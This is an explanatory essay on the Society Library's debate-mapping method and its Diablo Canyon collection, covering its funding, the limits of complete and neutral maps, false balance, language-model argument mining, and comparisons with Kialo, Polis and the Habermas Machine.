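# The Society Library's case for mapping public debates, compared with other tools for collective reasoning

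## What the Society Library makes and why it expects this to help

The Society Library is a small American nonprofit that collects the arguments people make in a public controversy and links them in a database that anyone can browse. Its founder, Jamie Joyce, calls such a database a debate map. The map starts with a question, such as whether a nuclear plant should close, then lays out the competing answers, the arguments for and against each answer, the individual statements in those arguments, and the evidence behind the statements.

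Joyce wants to improve collective epistemics, meaning how well a group or society forms beliefs, shares evidence and corrects errors. Other projects with a similar aim make opinion maps, which use people's votes to show who agrees with which statements. A debate map records the reasons people give and doesn't need votes. Nearly everything public about how the Society Library works comes from Joyce's own interviews and posts.

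### From an "Internet Government" to a library

Joyce came to this work from international sustainable development, where she oversaw 30 projects in more than 20 countries, according to FWD50's *Jamie Joyce*, a speaker biography for a 2020 conference. In *Mapping policy issues with debate graphs*, on the forum Hacker News, she wrote as JamieTheJoyce that the idea came from Benjamin Franklin's autobiography. Franklin describes the debates at the Junto, his discussion club, which went on to create the first public subscription library in the United States. She was struck by the phrase "in the sincere spirit of inquiry after truth". The organization's legal name, the Benjamin Franklin Society Library, reflects this influence.

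The Society Library originally planned to do much more than build a library. Its early profile on Handshake, a job site for students (*The Society Library*), promised an "Internet Government" that would reinvent the legislative process without replacing it. Staff would gather arguments from across the web, sort and map them, and put them through a two-chamber process meant to resist corruption, misinformation and the tyranny of the majority. The plans also included an "AI Politician". The podcast Finding My Quiet Place (2019) introduced Joyce as founder and CEO of both the Society Library and the Internet Government. A year later, her conference biography listed the Internet Government beside two other projects, the Great American Debate (on climate change) and COVIDConvo. By July 2024, when Joyce appeared on the podcast You Are Not So Smart (*YANSS 292*), her biography no longer mentioned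 the Internet Government, and she was mapping debates about AI. The first stage of the original plan, gathering and mapping arguments, had survived.

The Society Library is a 501(c)(3) charity based in Orlando, Florida, so donors can deduct their gifts from tax. It has held that status since November 2014, according to the nonprofit directory page *BENJAMIN FRANKLIN SOCIETY LIBRARY INC*, which also lists its 2022 revenue as $172,267. Cause IQ's *Benjamin Franklin Society Library*, a summary of tax filings, lists 2023 revenue of $189,311, all from grants and contributions, and spending of $47,895, a little over half of which was Joyce's pay of $25,240. There were no full-time employees. Cause IQ lists grants of $50,000 from Founders Pledge, $45,000 and $38,000 from FOIC Charity, $10,000 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, and $8,000 from the Internet Archive. Joyce has also worked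 for the Internet Archive, directing the US division of Democracy's Library, its collection of government documents. The Society Library offers consulting, but its 2023 filing shows no income from services. Six supporters had given $103 through its charity page on the prediction-market site Manifold Markets, *The Society Library*.

The organisation still seems to be active as of 2026. A directory entry last indexed in May of that year, Deep Tech Week's *The Society Library*, lists Joyce as president, Sharon Hammond as chief operating officer and treasurer, and Stephen Wicklund as software developer. It also lists several ways of browsing the databases, AI tools that collect and check claims, and internships that have drawn students from 32 institutions. The entry is weak evidence of how much work is going on, since such text can go unchanged for years. Charity Navigator's *Benjamin Franklin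 Society Library Inc* gives no rating because the evaluator has not received the data it needs.

### How the staff build a debate map

A position is one of the competing answers to the question under debate. A claim is a single statement that someone can support or dispute. An argument is a set of linked claims offered for or against a position or another claim.

Joyce gave her fullest description of the process to the podcaster Jim Rutt around December 2022, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 076*. The staff begin with what they call a topic flyover, in which they survey an issue and list its largest headings. For nuclear energy, these include waste, safety, cost and the time it takes to build a reactor. They then collect material under each heading, break it down, identify subtopics and collect material on those. They continue to alternate between surveying and collecting until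 they run out of money or have covered the subject.

The material can come from anywhere. *Jamie Joyce and The Society Library* (2022) is a blogger's lightly edited set of quotations from another podcast interview. In it, Joyce lists books, scholarly articles, government and industry reports, TikTok, Twitter and documentaries. The organisation's statement of its virtues, which You Are Not So Smart reproduces, also commits the staff to examining conspiratorial websites, online rants and memes fairly, on the grounds that any of them may contain a truth.

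The analysts extract individual claims from each source. Each claim gets its own entry in the database, with the quotation it came from and a link to an archived copy of the source. If the same claim appears in another article or video, the analysts add that quotation to the existing entry, so a reader can see many of the places where people have made it. The entry can also hold other wordings of the claim, some for a child's reading level and some for specialists, along with videos and images that express it. Joyce's example was the claim that nuclear power is the safest way to produce energy. A politician, a podcaster and an engineer would each word that differently, and the library wants to keep all their versions in one entry.

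Analysts steelman the views they find, which means they restate each one in its strongest form before judging it. Joyce says this is one of 22 methods the staff use to counter their own bias.

Next they cluster the claims by topic and see which questions people are actually arguing about. The order matters to Joyce. Any question rules some information out as irrelevant, so if the staff wrote the question first they would be deciding in advance what counted. On climate change, she told The Jim Rutt Show, they found about 278 subtopics in the American debate, and all of them fitted under six questions: what climate change is, whether it is happening, what causes it, what its effects are, what people could or should do about it, and why the debate has lasted so long. Joyce counts five of these as "is" questions, about facts, and one as an "ought" question, about what to do. She says the method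 is the same for both. On COVID-19, one "is" question was what the virus was, and the answers people gave included a natural virus that had passed from animals to humans, a leak from a laboratory and a bioweapon that someone released on purpose. (Neither collection was finished at the time of the interview.)

In the last step, the analysts link these parts. Each question has positions under it, each position has arguments for and against it, each argument has claims, and each claim has evidence. A claim can also have arguments for and against it, with their own claims, so the pattern repeats for as many levels as the analysts have time to map.

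Joyce thinks this distinguishes the library from Wikipedia, which she admires and edits. An encyclopedia has to fit a topic on a page, so its editors decide how much weight each view deserves and summarise the rest in phrases like "evidence suggests". Joyce compares such a phrase to a compressed file. She would rather show the reader which studies it refers to, what methods the researchers used and whether anyone has repeated the work. This means more work for both readers and staff, and the library tries to make reading easier by offering the same database in other forms. One of them, the Society Library paper, looks like an ordinary document, but readers can click on a sentence to see the arguments behind it.

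### The Diablo Canyon collection

The first map the staff published concerned Diablo Canyon, the last working nuclear power plant in California, whose two reactors were due to shut down in 2024 and 2025. With what Joyce described to Rutt as a modest grant, the team set out to map the single question of what should happen to the plant. The collection is a slightly untypical example of the method because the question came from outside and only the answers emerged from the claims.

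The team built a database of about 5,000 arguments from news articles, scholarly papers, books, documentaries, television clips, websites and politicians' statements. The arguments cover economics, safety, politics, the environment and ethics. Joyce, writing as JamieTheJoyce, later said that mapping nuclear policy by hand had taken her team thousands of hours.

The arguments supported nine positions. Joyce named several: the plant could close on schedule, close at once, stay open, stay open only as a "polygeneration" facility (one that makes other useful products besides electricity), or become a different type of reactor. It could also stay open on condition that another operator replaced PG&E, the utility that runs it. Someone who holds this last view trusts the reactors but not the company, and in a yes-or-no debate would have to side with people who disagree with them about one or the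 other.

The view that the plant should stay open shows how a position leads down to evidence. This example is drawn from the public dispute, and the library's own entries may word or arrange it differently. One argument for the position is that closing the plant would make California's electricity dirtier. That argument needs at least two claims, that other power stations would have to replace the lost electricity and that the replacements would pollute more. Gene Nelson, a cofounder of the group Californians for Green Nuclear Power, made a version of the second claim. According to the American Nuclear Society, he wrote that state officials planned to replace the plant's output mostly with coal-fired power from Wyoming. His evidence was four clues in filings at the California Public Utilities Commission, the state's utility regulator.

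So the chain ends in documents that a reader can open. A reader who does so might decide that the four clues don't show what Nelson thinks they show. On a debate map, that objection attaches only to the claim about Wyoming coal, whereas in an ordinary dispute it might count against nuclear power in general. The argument about dirtier electricity might still be supported by a different claim, such as that gas plants would fill the gap, and the other arguments for keeping the plant open are unaffected.

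The opposing positions have similar chains. According to CSPG (2022), a poster archive, the plant lies less than a mile from an offshore fault line. This claim could support a safety argument for closing the plant at once. It also bears on every position that keeps reactors running at the site, whoever operates them. In a linked database, the analysts can record the claim once and connect it wherever it is relevant.

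California eventually reversed its decision to close the plant. PBS SoCal's *Diablo Canyon* attributes the reversal to extreme weather and the state's clean energy goals.

### Five premises

A theory of change is an organisation's account of how its activities should lead to the results it wants. The Society Library does not seem to have published one under that name. Charity Navigator lists its formal mission as creating a humanity that "functionally negotiates ideological differences", which is a goal with very little explanation of how to reach it. The longer mission text on the Manifold Markets page comes closest to providing that explanation. The five premises below are a reconstruction from that text and from Joyce's interviews, and the wording and numbering are not hers.

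Each step depends on the one before it, but can fail even if the earlier ones succeed. A map could be complete and fair and still not help a reader who skims it, and a reader could learn a great deal from the map without any official changing a decision.

1. Public reasoning suffers because arguments and evidence are scattered, hidden or distorted. The mission text divides the trouble into external and internal forces. Among the external ones are echo chambers and the removal of speakers from platforms, which put information out of reach, as well as propaganda, technical jargon and the sheer quantity of material. The internal ones are cognitive biases and bad logic. Joyce has seen some of the scattering close up. Before she took over her programme at the Internet Archive, she led a small team that found more than 70 ways in which the management of knowledge in the United States is "challenged,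 broken, or not linked", in the words of a biography from FWD50.

2. Analysts can collect and structure a debate's full range. This covers unpopular and absurd views as well as respectable ones. When Rutt asked whether a database about the Earth would include people who believe it is flat, Joyce said that it certainly would, with the counterarguments attached. Her reasoning was partly practical: once the exchange is in the library, people do not have to keep having it from scratch.

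3. They can do this without steering readers. The statement of virtues puts the aim in one line: "we exist to change the context in which people think", as opposed to what they think. In practice the staff lay out the positions with their evidence, mark the places where they found none, and do not label any claim true or false. Some critics on Twitter have accused the library of false balance, which is presenting views side by side so that they seem equally well supported when they are not. Joyce's answer is that the evidence attached to each claim gives the reader the means to tell them apart.

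4. People who use the result judge better. Joyce expects the map to save a reader thousands of hours of research, and to let people meet an opponent's best arguments without the opponent, which may be less aggravating than a fight on social media. She is more guarded about this premise than about the others. She told Rutt that the library might make a difference to how people think or might not, that changing their minds is not its job, and that she would like to measure whether it reduces polarisation.

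5. Better judgement reaches actual decisions. Here the library needs more than readers, and Joyce's proposed tool, which she has described as a service for city councils, is the micro-vote: a judgement on one small consideration, recorded separately and then combined with others into a decision. Her complaint, in *Jamie Joyce and The Society Library*, is that people usually decide inside "the black box of their own minds", where neither they nor anyone else can spot the mistake. A decision-maker using her model goes through the arguments for and against one at a time and votes on each. At the end the model adds up the votes by topic, so that a council member can see where they came down on the economics of a proposal, where on its environmental effects, and whether their objection is to the idea or only to the way someone plans to carry it out.

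## Whether a debate can be mapped completely and neutrally

The Society Library's theory of change requires its analysts to collect the full range of a debate and present it without steering readers. Whether they can collect the full range depends on what "full" means.

### What a complete map would contain

Nobody can build a map that is complete in the sense of holding every statement anyone has made about a question, because people keep talking, and Joyce doesn't claim she can. She told The Jim Rutt Show that the range of what people believe is arguably infinite but her resources are limited. Her speaker biography from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that runs workshops on new technologies, describes the narrower aim of creating a database of "all the detectable argumentation from all detectable points of view".

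A more useful target is every distinct argument, with the repeats merged. Merging can shorten the list a great deal. The Agora's *Project Report* describes a small 2026 project on the wealth tax that drew 456 claims from 17 debates and reduced them to 37 "canonical positions". (Most of the 37 are statements about facts or values, so they are closer to distinct claims than to competing answers.)

But a shorter list may still be incomplete. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied 1,039 short essays written for 195 New York Times debates, or about five per debate. Within a debate, 65.3% of the writers' main arguments matched nobody else's. A sixth writer would therefore probably add another new argument, and it's hard to know how many writers it would take before new arguments stopped appearing. Editors may have picked writers who would disagree, so ordinary sources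 probably repeat each other more.

Deciding what counts as a repeat also takes judgement. Two of the researchers independently labelled 100 pairs of arguments by how much the two arguments overlapped. Their agreement was 0.61 when they used four degrees of overlap and 0.80 after they merged the four into two, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

It is much easier to include every position that has a following. The Diablo Canyon map has nine positions, and anyone who knows the dispute can check whether theirs is missing. The Society Library can most reasonably claim this kind of completeness, although its stated virtues, as reproduced by You Are Not So Smart, go further and commit the staff to "actively seek out fringe, isolated, or distant ideas".

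Joyce gives a good example of why fringe ideas matter. Her analysts noticed hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin in March 2020, when few people were discussing them in connection with COVID-19. A rule that admitted only popular ideas would have left them out. However, the library had only a small, one-time grant for the subject and couldn't keep following the two drugs as they became major political topics. Even a map that covers every position can be badly out of date within months.

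### The cost of collecting and linking

The Diablo Canyon map took thousands of hours for about 5,000 arguments, and JamieTheJoyce still asked readers to excuse its "unprocessed/messy data". Even 2,000 hours would be 24 minutes per argument. By 2022 the climate collection held hundreds of thousands of claims, according to Joyce, across 278 subtopics and six questions. At the same rate, 200,000 claims would take one person 80,000 hours, or about 40 years of full-time work.

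This is only a rough guide, since a claim is smaller than an argument and may take less time. But the charity had no full-time employees in 2023, and it's not surprising that neither the climate nor the COVID-19 collection was ready to publish when Joyce spoke to Rutt.

Much of the difficulty comes from linking items, because any two in a database might be related. A database of *n* items has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 5,000 items form 12,497,500. An analyst who spent ten seconds on each pair would need almost 35,000 hours. Checking every pair would still miss some connections, because some claims support a conclusion only together, like the two claims behind the argument that closing Diablo Canyon would make electricity dirtier.

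Analysts can avoid most of this work by building a tree. They file each item under one parent, which takes 4,999 links, and never compare it with most of the others. As a result, they miss connections. For example, they might file the claim about the offshore fault under safety. The claim also belongs in the economic argument, because protecting reactors against earthquakes costs money, but an analyst working on economics may never see it. The Society Library's database doesn't have to be a strict tree, because staff can connect a claim in several places, but someone still has to notice each connection. Foresight Institute's summary of one of Joyce's talks, *Bridging to the Gap to the Security Field @ Intelligent Cooperation Workshop*, identifies linking premises by their meaning as a remaining challenge.

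### What language models can take over

Joyce hopes that language models, the technology behind chatbots, will lower these costs. In 2022 she told Rutt that a volunteer had used ChatGPT for parts of the method, with extremely good results. She still expected to need people, partly because many of the government reports she relied on were scattered across agency websites and might not be in the models' training data. By 2024 the library was creating its own models to collect arguments from different points of view. JamieTheJoyce has since described automating the maps with language models and search tools that act on their own.

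Recent tests suggest that models are very good at extracting claims but much less reliable at working out how the claims fit together. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) introduced Claimify, a Microsoft Research tool that runs on GPT-4o. In a test on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, 99% of the claims Claimify extracted followed from the source text.

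Claimify achieves this partly by discarding sentences that remain ambiguous in context and anything that nobody could verify. That would remove a lot of what people say about Diablo Canyon, including arguments about whether it's fair to leave nuclear waste to later generations. A chatbot's tidy prose is also easier to break down into claims than an angry video.

Sorting claims by side is harder. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could classify online comments on eight topics, including nuclear energy, as for, against or not an argument. The best model, GPT-5.2, was right 78.0% of the time, and taking a vote across four wordings of the question raised this only to 80.4%. It scored 91.9% on material from debate websites, where it had only two labels to choose from. On the comments, the models' most common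 mistake was to classify a neutral sentence as an argument, and implied criticism also led to errors. At 78% accuracy, a map of 5,000 items would have about 1,100 on the wrong side or wrongly included.

Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues tried to build whole argument maps in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026). Their system picks out the premises and conclusions in a text, identifies the main conclusion, then works backwards to find which premises support or attack it, which support or attack those, and so on. On 42 textbook arguments, each only a few sentences long, it found 73% of the components, and 81% of the links it drew between matching components were correct.

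On longer student essays, its score for links fell to 0.41 out of 100. Much of this was due to strict marking. A component counted only if the system chose exactly the same words as the human annotators, and any mismatch also lowered the score for links. Even when the researchers supplied the correct components, the system scored 22.88, against 55.72 for an older specialised system. It did beat the older system on short biomedical abstracts, again with the components supplied. Its maps also varied considerably between runs. Stronger models have come out since these tests, so a team starting now would probably do better.

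Asking a model to list the arguments, instead of reading what people have written, would be a poor way for the staff to build a library of what people actually think. Kim and colleagues asked five models to write deliberately varied essays on the New York Times questions. A typical model produced about half of the distinct main arguments that the human writers had made, and all five together produced 73.9%. Together, the models recovered 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made but only 67.8% of those made by a single writer. In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, one writer argued that purification rituals are really a search for the sacred, and only one of the five models produced anything similar. Depending on the model, between 40% and 52% of its arguments matched none of the writers' arguments. These might be good arguments, but the library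 would have no evidence that anybody holds them.

So people still have to check the output. *GroundWork* (2026), which proposes a way for people and models to build arguments together, also argues that users need to inspect, correct, compare and revise what the model produces. A reviewer can fix a bad link fairly quickly, but a link or argument that the model left out is much harder to spot because there is nothing on the screen to correct.

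### Where judgement enters

Even with unlimited time, the staff would have to make choices that affect what readers take away. Joyce accepts this, saying in *Jamie Joyce and The Society Library* that "there are still decisions being made" about how to classify, tag, clean up and steelman the material. Rutt's question about people who believe the Earth is flat illustrates these decisions.

Someone has to decide what to include. Joyce would include the claim that the Earth is flat, because it is popular enough to have attracted media attention and so may be worth the money. This is sensible, but it means that an idea's popularity affects whether it gets an analyst's time, and less popular ideas would probably have to wait.

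The analysts then have to word the claims. Suppose a flat-Earther writes that every photograph from space is a fake. An analyst who steelmans this might write that ordinary people can't verify such photographs themselves. This is easier to defend, but it's a different claim, and the flat-Earther may not recognise it. The library keeps the original quotation with the entry, so a careful reader can at least compare the two.

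How the staff classify a claim also affects how readers see it. The claim looks like a scientific hypothesis if it is filed under the shape of the Earth, but readers will assume it is false before they open it if it is filed under conspiracy theories. Mike Olson, a cataloguing librarian, argued in a 2025 essay that neutral classification doesn't exist. He notes that the Dewey Decimal system, which many libraries use to arrange their shelves, still put homosexuality under social problems in 1989. The Library of Congress used "Illegal aliens" as a subject heading for decades. A reader of the essay replied that a printed book can have only one place on the shelf but any number of subject headings. The Society Library has a similar advantage because its staff can connect a claim to several topics, though they still have to name those topics.

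The wording of the question can favour one side. "What shape is the Earth?" allows flatness as a possible answer, whereas "Why do some people believe the Earth is flat?" presents it as a mistake to explain. Joyce's practice of collecting claims before writing the question helps, but by then the analysts have chosen which sources to read, and they also decide how to divide the claims into clusters.

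Finally, a map can give a false impression of how much weight each side deserves. If an analyst recorded thirty arguments for a flat Earth and thirty against, all with sources, the two sides would look evenly matched. The library doesn't mark any claim as true or false, so readers have to work out from the evidence that they aren't.

### False balance

There is good evidence that many readers won't work it out. The psychologist Derek Koehler ran several experiments on this for *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016). In one, described in Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance*, 393 people saw exactly how many economists on an expert panel took each side of four questions. The economists largely agreed about carbon taxes and surge pricing for taxis, but disagreed about the minimum wage and how information technology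 affects jobs. About half the participants also read brief comments from economists on both sides of each question.

The comments made no difference on the two questions that really divided the economists. But people who read them saw less contrast between those questions and the ones the economists agreed on, even though they had the exact numbers. According to The Narwhal, Koehler found a similar effect with film critics' opinions, so strong political feelings can't be the whole explanation.

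In three experiments on climate change, Imundo and the psychologist David Rapp (2021) found that reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimates of how much experts agree. This happened even when the consensus view appeared beside the contrarian one, and whether or not the contrarian was an expert.

These results are a problem for Joyce's reply to her critics. She says readers can judge each claim by the evidence attached to it and by labels, such as the one for claims that the staff haven't fact-checked. But a label like this covers only one claim, so it gives readers less information about the overall state of opinion than Koehler's exact count did, and even that count wasn't enough.

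Reading a statement afterwards about where the weight of evidence lay did seem to help people in Imundo and Rapp's experiments. Some news organisations, including the BBC, similarly tell their audience where most experts stand, according to *Why People Are Confused About What Experts Really Think*. Koehler's experiments suggest that this doesn't fully solve the problem, since the comments still misled people who had the exact count. The library could add such a statement without declaring anything true. For example, it could put a sourced claim at the top of the flat-Earth position about how many scientists reject it. This would suit Joyce's approach, since she told Rutt that she wants readers to see what kind of consensus exists. But putting that claim first would mean deciding that it matters more than the others, and she has been reluctant to make such decisions for readers.

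The experiments may overstate the danger. Participants in the economics experiment read a few short comments, whereas someone using a debate map can follow an argument down to its sources. The researchers also measured what participants thought experts believed, not how well participants judged the evidence. Still, many visitors will look only at the top of a map, which puts them in much the same situation as Koehler's participants.

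Wikipedia handles the problem with a rule of due weight. As Joyce describes it, the editors leave out ideas that would get more attention than they deserve. A reader gets a quick overall picture but has to trust the editors. Joyce thinks this works well for science and history and badly for polarising topics. She says that she once tried to remove biased wording from a page, that another editor kept restoring it, and that after they had reversed each other's changes within seconds, several times over, she received a warning. (The other editor presumably also thought they were defending a neutral page.)

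Rutt suggested combining the two approaches. An encyclopedia article about the Earth could mention flat-Earthers in a sentence and link to the library's map of their arguments. Readers would then learn how seriously to take the idea before they saw the strongest case for it, without anyone having to omit that case. Joyce had already proposed a similar arrangement to some people at Wikipedia, but in 2022 she reported no progress.

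### Safeguards and outside checks

The Society Library used to promise equal inquiry into all points of view. It changed this to equal scrutiny in response to complaints on Twitter that it was giving harmful ideas a platform. The new wording better describes what the staff do, but it doesn't change how a page looks to someone who skims it.

Most of the other safeguards are meant to keep the analysts' own views from affecting the work. Joyce's 22 methods against bias include using search engines that draw on sources with different political leanings. They also include a devil's advocacy exercise from a CIA handbook, in which analysts turn a claim into its opposite and then make the strongest case for that opposite. The exercise is a good way to find arguments that analysts would rather avoid. It could also make false balance worse, because it produces a polished case against every claim, whether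 or not anyone believes the opposite.

Nobody independent seems to have checked any of these safeguards. Joyce mentions the library's platinum transparency rating from GuideStar, a directory of charities, but that rating concerns what the organisation discloses about itself. The library's policies on knowledge are public, and anyone can comment on them, but outsiders can't tell from the policies how well the staff follow them.

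Joyce has proposed two stronger tests. One is to have several people label the same material separately and measure how often they agree. The other is what she calls a "twin system", in which a second group, possibly open to the public, does the same work as the library's staff. Both were still plans in 2022.

Building every map twice would double a cost that the library already can't afford, but measuring agreement on a sample would be cheap. *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (2026) did this with 60 sentences from scientific papers. Three people independently decided which sentences contained claims, and their agreement scored 0.80, where 1 is perfect. In a similar test by Metropolitansky and Larson, annotators scored 0.44 in a practice round and 0.72 after more practice and discussion. Both tests only measured agreement on whether a sentence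 contained a certain kind of claim. The Society Library's analysts would probably agree less often about how to steelman a claim or where to file it.

A high score wouldn't rule out a bias that all the analysts share. A public team would be a better test for such a bias if its members came from different sides of the debate and hadn't learned the method from the library's staff.

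## How Kialo, Polis and AI-assisted deliberation differ from a debate library

The Society Library's analysts decide what goes into a debate map and how to word it. Other projects leave much of this work to the public or to software. Kialo, a debate website, collects the reasons people give, as the Society Library does. Polis, an online voting tool, instead shows how opinions are distributed, and the Habermas Machine, an experimental AI system from Google DeepMind, writes a text that a group can accept.

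The differences are easiest to see with a single question, such as what should happen to a nuclear plant like Diablo Canyon.

| Tool | What goes in | Who does the work | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society Library | Articles, reports, videos and posts about the plant | Trained analysts | A debate map of positions, arguments, claims and evidence |
| Kialo | Short claims that visitors write | Visitors and moderators | A tree of pros and cons, sorted by rating |
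| Polis | Short statements about the plant, and votes on them | Organisers and participants write statements, participants vote, and software groups the voters | An opinion map |
| Habermas Machine | A paragraph from each member of a small group, then criticisms of a draft | Language models write drafts, and members rank and criticise them | A statement that most of the group can endorse |

A council member who wanted to know whether closing the plant would make electricity dirtier could look at the debate map or Kialo. Polis would be more useful for finding out whether residents object to the reactors or only to their operator, PG&E. The Habermas Machine could help a committee draft a resolution.

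### Kialo

Kialo opened to the public in August 2017. Its founder, the entrepreneur Errikos Pitsos, runs it as a company, but the public and schools can use it for free. David Price and the former Australian minister Peter Baldwin founded a forerunner in 2008, a website for mapping policy arguments called Debategraph. The White House and the British Foreign Office used it.

A Kialo debate starts with a thesis, such as "Diablo Canyon should stay open". Visitors can add claims of up to 500 characters to a column of pros or a column of cons below it. Each claim can have its own pros and cons, as on a debate map. A debate can also start with several theses, so it could hold all nine positions in the Society Library's map.

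Registered users of Kialo rate how much impact a claim has on the one above it, and the site sorts claims by average rating. This gives readers some guidance on which arguments matter, something the Society Library avoids doing. But the ratings reflect what users found persuasive, and those users may never have checked the evidence.

Open contribution saves a lot of money. By July 2023 Kialo reported more than 18,000 public debates, 720,000 claims and a million votes, far more material than the Society Library's staff could have produced. But Kialo's debates average only about 40 claims each, while the Society Library collected about 5,000 arguments on Diablo Canyon alone. Kialo's claims also average only about 1.4 votes each, so many of the ratings probably reflect very few people's views.

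Kialo's main weakness is that it covers only the arguments people bring to the site, whereas a Society Library analyst can find an argument in a regulator's files or on TikTok even if its author has never heard of the library. Pitsos responds that once a debate has over 2,000 unique arguments, it will be hard to think of one that's missing. That may be true of the largest debates, but the average one is far smaller.

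### How Polis groups people

Polis users vote on short statements instead of building arguments. As Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain in *Polis*, an organiser asks an open question and writes a few statements to start the conversation. Participants see one statement at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can add their own statements for others to vote on, but they can't reply to anyone.

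Polis puts the votes in a matrix, with a row for each person and a column for each statement. An agreement counts as +1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Most people vote on only some of the statements, so the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out people who cast fewer than seven votes.

In a Polis conversation with 100 statements, each person's votes give them 100 coordinates. To plot people on a flat map, Polis reduces these to two using principal component analysis. The first axis is the direction along which people's votes differ most, and the second is the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining difference. People who voted alike appear close together on the map.

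Next, the software divides the people in the picture into groups. It assigns each person to the nearest group centre, recalculates the centres and repeats until the groups stop changing. It does this for two to five groups and keeps the number that gives the most compact and distinct groups.

The picture leaves out much of the variation in votes. In a 2015 conversation about how Taiwan should regulate Uber, the two axes captured only about 28% of it. Grossi also points out in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) that principal component analysis isn't designed for agree-or-disagree data, and that some people may end up in a group whose centre is far from their own views.

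### How Polis measures consensus

Polis also looks for statements that appeal to every group. For each group *g* and statement *s*, it estimates the chance that a member of the group would agree:

P(*g*, *s*) = (1 + number in *g* who agreed) / (2 + number in *g* who voted)

The added 1 and 2 smooth the estimate. It starts at one half when nobody has voted, and a couple of votes can't push it to 0 or 1. The group-informed consensus score is the product of these estimates across all the groups:

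C(*s*) = P(*A*, *s*) × P(*B*, *s*) × …

Suppose group A has 80 people, most of whom want to keep a nuclear plant open, and group B has 20 people, most of whom want to close it. If 72 people in A and 4 in B agree with the statement "The plant should run for as long as possible", its score is 73/82 × 5/22, or about 0.20. If 56 people in A and 14 in B agree with "The plant needs an independent earthquake study", its score is 57/82 × 15/22, or about 0.47. The second statement scores much higher, although it has 70 supporters and the first has 76.

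This stops a large group from outvoting a small one, but it also gives the 20 people in B as much influence on the score as the 80 in A. The score further depends on how the software divides people into groups. If it split A into two groups of 40 that voted identically, the earthquake study's score would fall to about 0.33 without anyone changing their vote.

In the Taiwanese conversation, supporters and opponents of Uber agreed that drivers should have liability insurance. Responses also depended on wording. Uber's opponents rejected the statement that taxi drivers have bad manners but didn't dispute that taxi services could improve. A debate map might list both statements under the quality of taxis without showing that only one divided people.

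### What a Polis result depends on

The number of groups Polis reports is less certain than it looks. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) studied 119 Polis conversations and recalculated the groups from the final votes in 112 of them. The number of groups changed in 42 of those. Polis updates its groups as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous result, so the number depends partly on how the conversation unfolded. Gelauff doesn't claim that the recalculated groups are better. Polis also always looks for at least two groups, so it may divide even a fairly united public.

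Participants also see only part of the conversation. In conversations where new statements kept appearing, the typical participant voted on 15% of those available. The formula for choosing the next statement strongly favours popular ones. After ten votes, a statement that everyone supported is 121 times as likely to appear as an otherwise similar one that everyone rejected. An unpopular position can therefore almost disappear, whereas the Society Library's staff would go looking for it. (From March 2025 to July 2026 a bug gave all statements roughly equal chances, so conversations from that period worked differently.)

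Organisers have a lot of influence as well. They typically wrote 23 opening statements, and they can reject any that participants submit.

Small and colleagues acknowledge several of these problems, including that moderation can introduce bias and that early participants miss later statements. They see the opinion map as material for later discussions, so an imperfect grouping matters less than it would in a binding vote. Organisers can also follow Gelauff's advice and reanalyse the votes, since Polis's code is open and organisers often publish the data.

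For someone who wants to understand a controversy, the bigger weakness is that Polis doesn't record why people agree. One person might want Diablo Canyon open because of climate change and another because of local jobs, and their votes would look the same. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that voting on separate statements may miss people's reasoning. Polis's makers left out replies on purpose, because threads make it easier to take a conversation off topic.

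### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine is named after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

Each member of a group of about five privately writes a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model writes many possible group statements. Another uses each person's paragraph to predict how that person would rank the statements. The software combines the predictions as in a ranked-choice election, giving each person equal weight, and shows the group the top-ranked statements. The members rank these themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The models then produce revised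 statements, and the members rank those too. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

To compare the system with people, the researchers made one member of each of 75 groups a mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for writing the statement their group preferred. The groups preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. That is a fairly small lead over amateurs, and it covers only first drafts, because the mediators didn't get a round of criticism. But the machine was much faster, taking seconds rather than minutes.

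The criticism round seemed to help. In three further sets of groups, members preferred the revised statement to the original between 64% and 68% of the time. People might simply like a text more after working on it, so the researchers also had the machine write new statements without access to the criticisms. Groups ranked these below the statements that used the criticisms.

People's own views also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, so a group with four members in favour and one against would score 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, but didn't change among people who only read each other's opinions. A virtual assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the UK population, produced similar results. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%,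 though views on Brexit didn't change.

More agreement doesn't mean better judgement, and the machine can't check facts. If everyone in a group wrongly believed that a nuclear plant could explode like an atomic bomb, the statement might repeat that error. The virtual assembly also left out the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies normally include. Tessler and colleagues reply that the machine should be one part of a larger process. In their 2026 paper, they suggest adding an AI "expert on tap" that would answer participants' questions from a vetted set of sources or a web search.

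Some critics object to consensus as a goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes an argument by Volpe that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never said discussion should aim at consensus. The system's makers reply that a group statement can describe remaining disagreement. They also found that revised statements gave minority opinions a weight of 36%, although the minority made up 29% of the group on average.

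Still, a short statement can't preserve much of the debate. Participants wrote about 65 words each, or roughly 325 for five people, while the machine's statements averaged 126 words in the comparison with human mediators. A debate map can keep an argument that only one person made, along with the evidence for it.

### Turning public votes into rules for an AI model

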